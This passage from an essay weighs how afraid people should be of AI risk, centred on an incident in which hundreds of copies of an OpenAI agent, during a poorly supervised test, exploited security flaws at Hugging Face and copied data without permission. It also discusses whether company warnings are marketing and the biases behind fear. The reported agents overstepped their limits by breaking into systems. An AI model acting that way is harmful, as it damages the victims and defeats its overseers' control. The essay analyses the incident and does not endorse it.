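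The incident provides less evidence about bolder policies. OpenAI paused some of its training and still had its largest planned run on hold in late August, which shows that a company can stop when it is alarmed enough. But one company pausing alone may not achieve much. Alexander guesses that removing any one company would slow AI progress by less than 10%, because its staff and computing power would go elsewhere. He favours a slowdown agreed between the companies and governments. The break-in at Hugging Face can't show whether China would join one or how anyone would check compliance.

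Fear can also make people too pessimistic about politics. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension didn't count as restricting a release, because the models were already on sale, but it showed that the government could restrict access to AI systems.

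### Are the companies' warnings just marketing?

Much of what the public knows about the dangers of AI comes from companies that profit from seeming powerful. In *Dear AI Companies*, the computer scientist Cal Newport calls their warnings "doom trolling". He imagines Ford announcing that its trucks might burst into flames and that it can't do anything about this while less cautious carmakers exist. He argues that AI companies should stop work immediately and try to stop everyone else if they believe their warnings, and that otherwise they are frightening millions of people to make money.

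One of Newport's readers pointed out a third possibility, that a company can sincerely believe its product is dangerous and go on selling it. Fossil fuel companies knew by the 1970s that their business posed grave risks, and they carried on because it was profitable. Newport may be right that such conduct is indefensible, but his argument is about how companies should behave and doesn't show that AI companies' warnings are false.

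On the opposite view, the warnings are especially credible because they damage the companies. American courts use a similar idea. They generally exclude second-hand statements, but one exception covers a statement so harmful to the speaker's own interests that a reasonable person would make it only if they believed it.

Neither view fits everything the companies say, so it makes sense to judge each statement by how much it could harm the company making it. A chief executive who says that superintelligence could one day end the world loses little by it and may impress investors, so the statement is weak evidence of danger. Anthropic's prospectus isn't strong evidence either, because companies selling shares list every serious risk they can think of, partly so that investors can't sue them later for hiding one. OpenAI's admission that it missed warning signs for weeks is much better evidence,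 because it makes the company look incompetent and gives regulators a reason to intervene.

OpenAI's statements about Hugging Face included both kinds. Marcus Hutchins, a cybersecurity expert, called the July announcement "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". Heather Ceylan, head of security at the software company Box, thought it made both companies look too good and let OpenAI show off a frightening capability while appearing responsible. They had a point about the July announcement, but the August report is harder to explain as publicity. Even there, OpenAI called the incident a warning shot "for us and for the world" and spread the blame by adding, probably correctly, that other companies' models would soon be as capable.

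The incident is very unlikely to have been a stunt, because Hugging Face reported the attack before it knew who was behind it, and outside investigators read the agents' transcripts. Alexander adds that a company wouldn't invent an incident that forced it to pause training, although he promised to "eat crow" if OpenAI had needed the pause anyway. Hutchins didn't think the attack was fake either. He thought the main point was that OpenAI had been "completely reckless", which is a good reason to be more worried.

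There is also some evidence that people at AI companies understate their fears in public. In a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Jacob Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private. If so, their public warnings are milder than their real opinions, which is the opposite of what the marketing theory predicts. But this is one former employee's account of private conversations.

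### Why people may be too afraid

Strong feelings are often insensitive to probability. In a 2001 experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, the typical participant would pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance of a painful electric shock, and only $10 to avoid a 99% chance. To avoid the same chances of losing $20, the amounts were $1 and $18. Someone who vividly imagines her children dying might feel almost as afraid at 0.1% as at 10%, so she can't judge from the strength of her fear which figure is closer to the truth.

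Stories can also increase fear without adding evidence. Agar and Vilaça (2025), in *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats*, distinguish worry that grows because of new evidence from worry that grows for other reasons, such as a well-made film. They argue that Skynet, the murderous AI in the *Terminator* films, has made superintelligence seem more threatening than the evidence warrants. They also fear that it diverts worry that people should direct at climate change. The Zurich experiments give little support to the idea of such diversion, at least for AI's present harms, since reading about catastrophe didn't consistently make people care less about them.

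Agar and Vilaça's first claim is plausible but hard to measure. In Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, robots wipe out humanity. Nobody could build such robots then, so the story didn't come from evidence about modern AI. That doesn't make it false, since people also told stories about flying machines crashing before any such machines existed. Agar and Vilaça say they haven't tried to estimate how likely a hostile superintelligence is. Without such an estimate, they can show that some of the worry comes from films, but not that there is too much of it.

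The Hugging Face incident was both new evidence and a very good story. The "in my bones" post compares it to Skynet and predicts that it will appear in history books alongside the 11 September attacks. One way to separate the evidence from the story is to describe the incident in boring language: during a poorly supervised test, several hundred copies of a program exploited security flaws and copied data without permission. If this version makes someone feel much safer, some of their fear came from words like "swarm". Some fear should remain, because even the boring version is alarming.

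### Why people may not be afraid enough

The same author also describes making the opposite error before July, when they dismissed more extreme fears partly because they wanted an "emotionally tolerable position". This resembles a response described in Kim Witte's theory, in which people who see no way to control a danger control their fear instead.

Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* describes other ways people dismissed the incident besides calling it a stunt. Some said that the agents had no real intentions, or that they were only imitating hacker stories in their training data. Both claims could be true, and Hugging Face would still have been hacked. Casey Newton, who wrote the column, disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic, which is a reason to check his arguments carefully but doesn't refute them.

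Money can distort judgement in several directions. An OpenAI engineer with valuable shares has a strong motive to see the incident as a bug that the company has fixed. Alexander accused Hugging Face of spinning the incident too. The company promotes AI models that anyone can download, and its chief executive shared posts praising one such model for its "heroic stand" against the attack, although the model had only analysed the records afterwards. Campaign groups may raise more money when their supporters are frightened.

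Habituation may become a bigger problem as AI break-ins that injure nobody grow more common. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley, who study near misses, found that people who had escaped harm in earlier hurricanes by luck were less inclined to prepare for the next one. Harmless break-ins could have the same effect on the public and on AI companies. Before the *Challenger* disaster, engineers repeatedly found damage to the rubber seals in the space shuttle's booster rockets. Each time a shuttle came home safely, NASA's managers became more confident that the damage was acceptable. On 28 January 1986 a seal failed shortly after *Challenger* launched, and all seven astronauts died.
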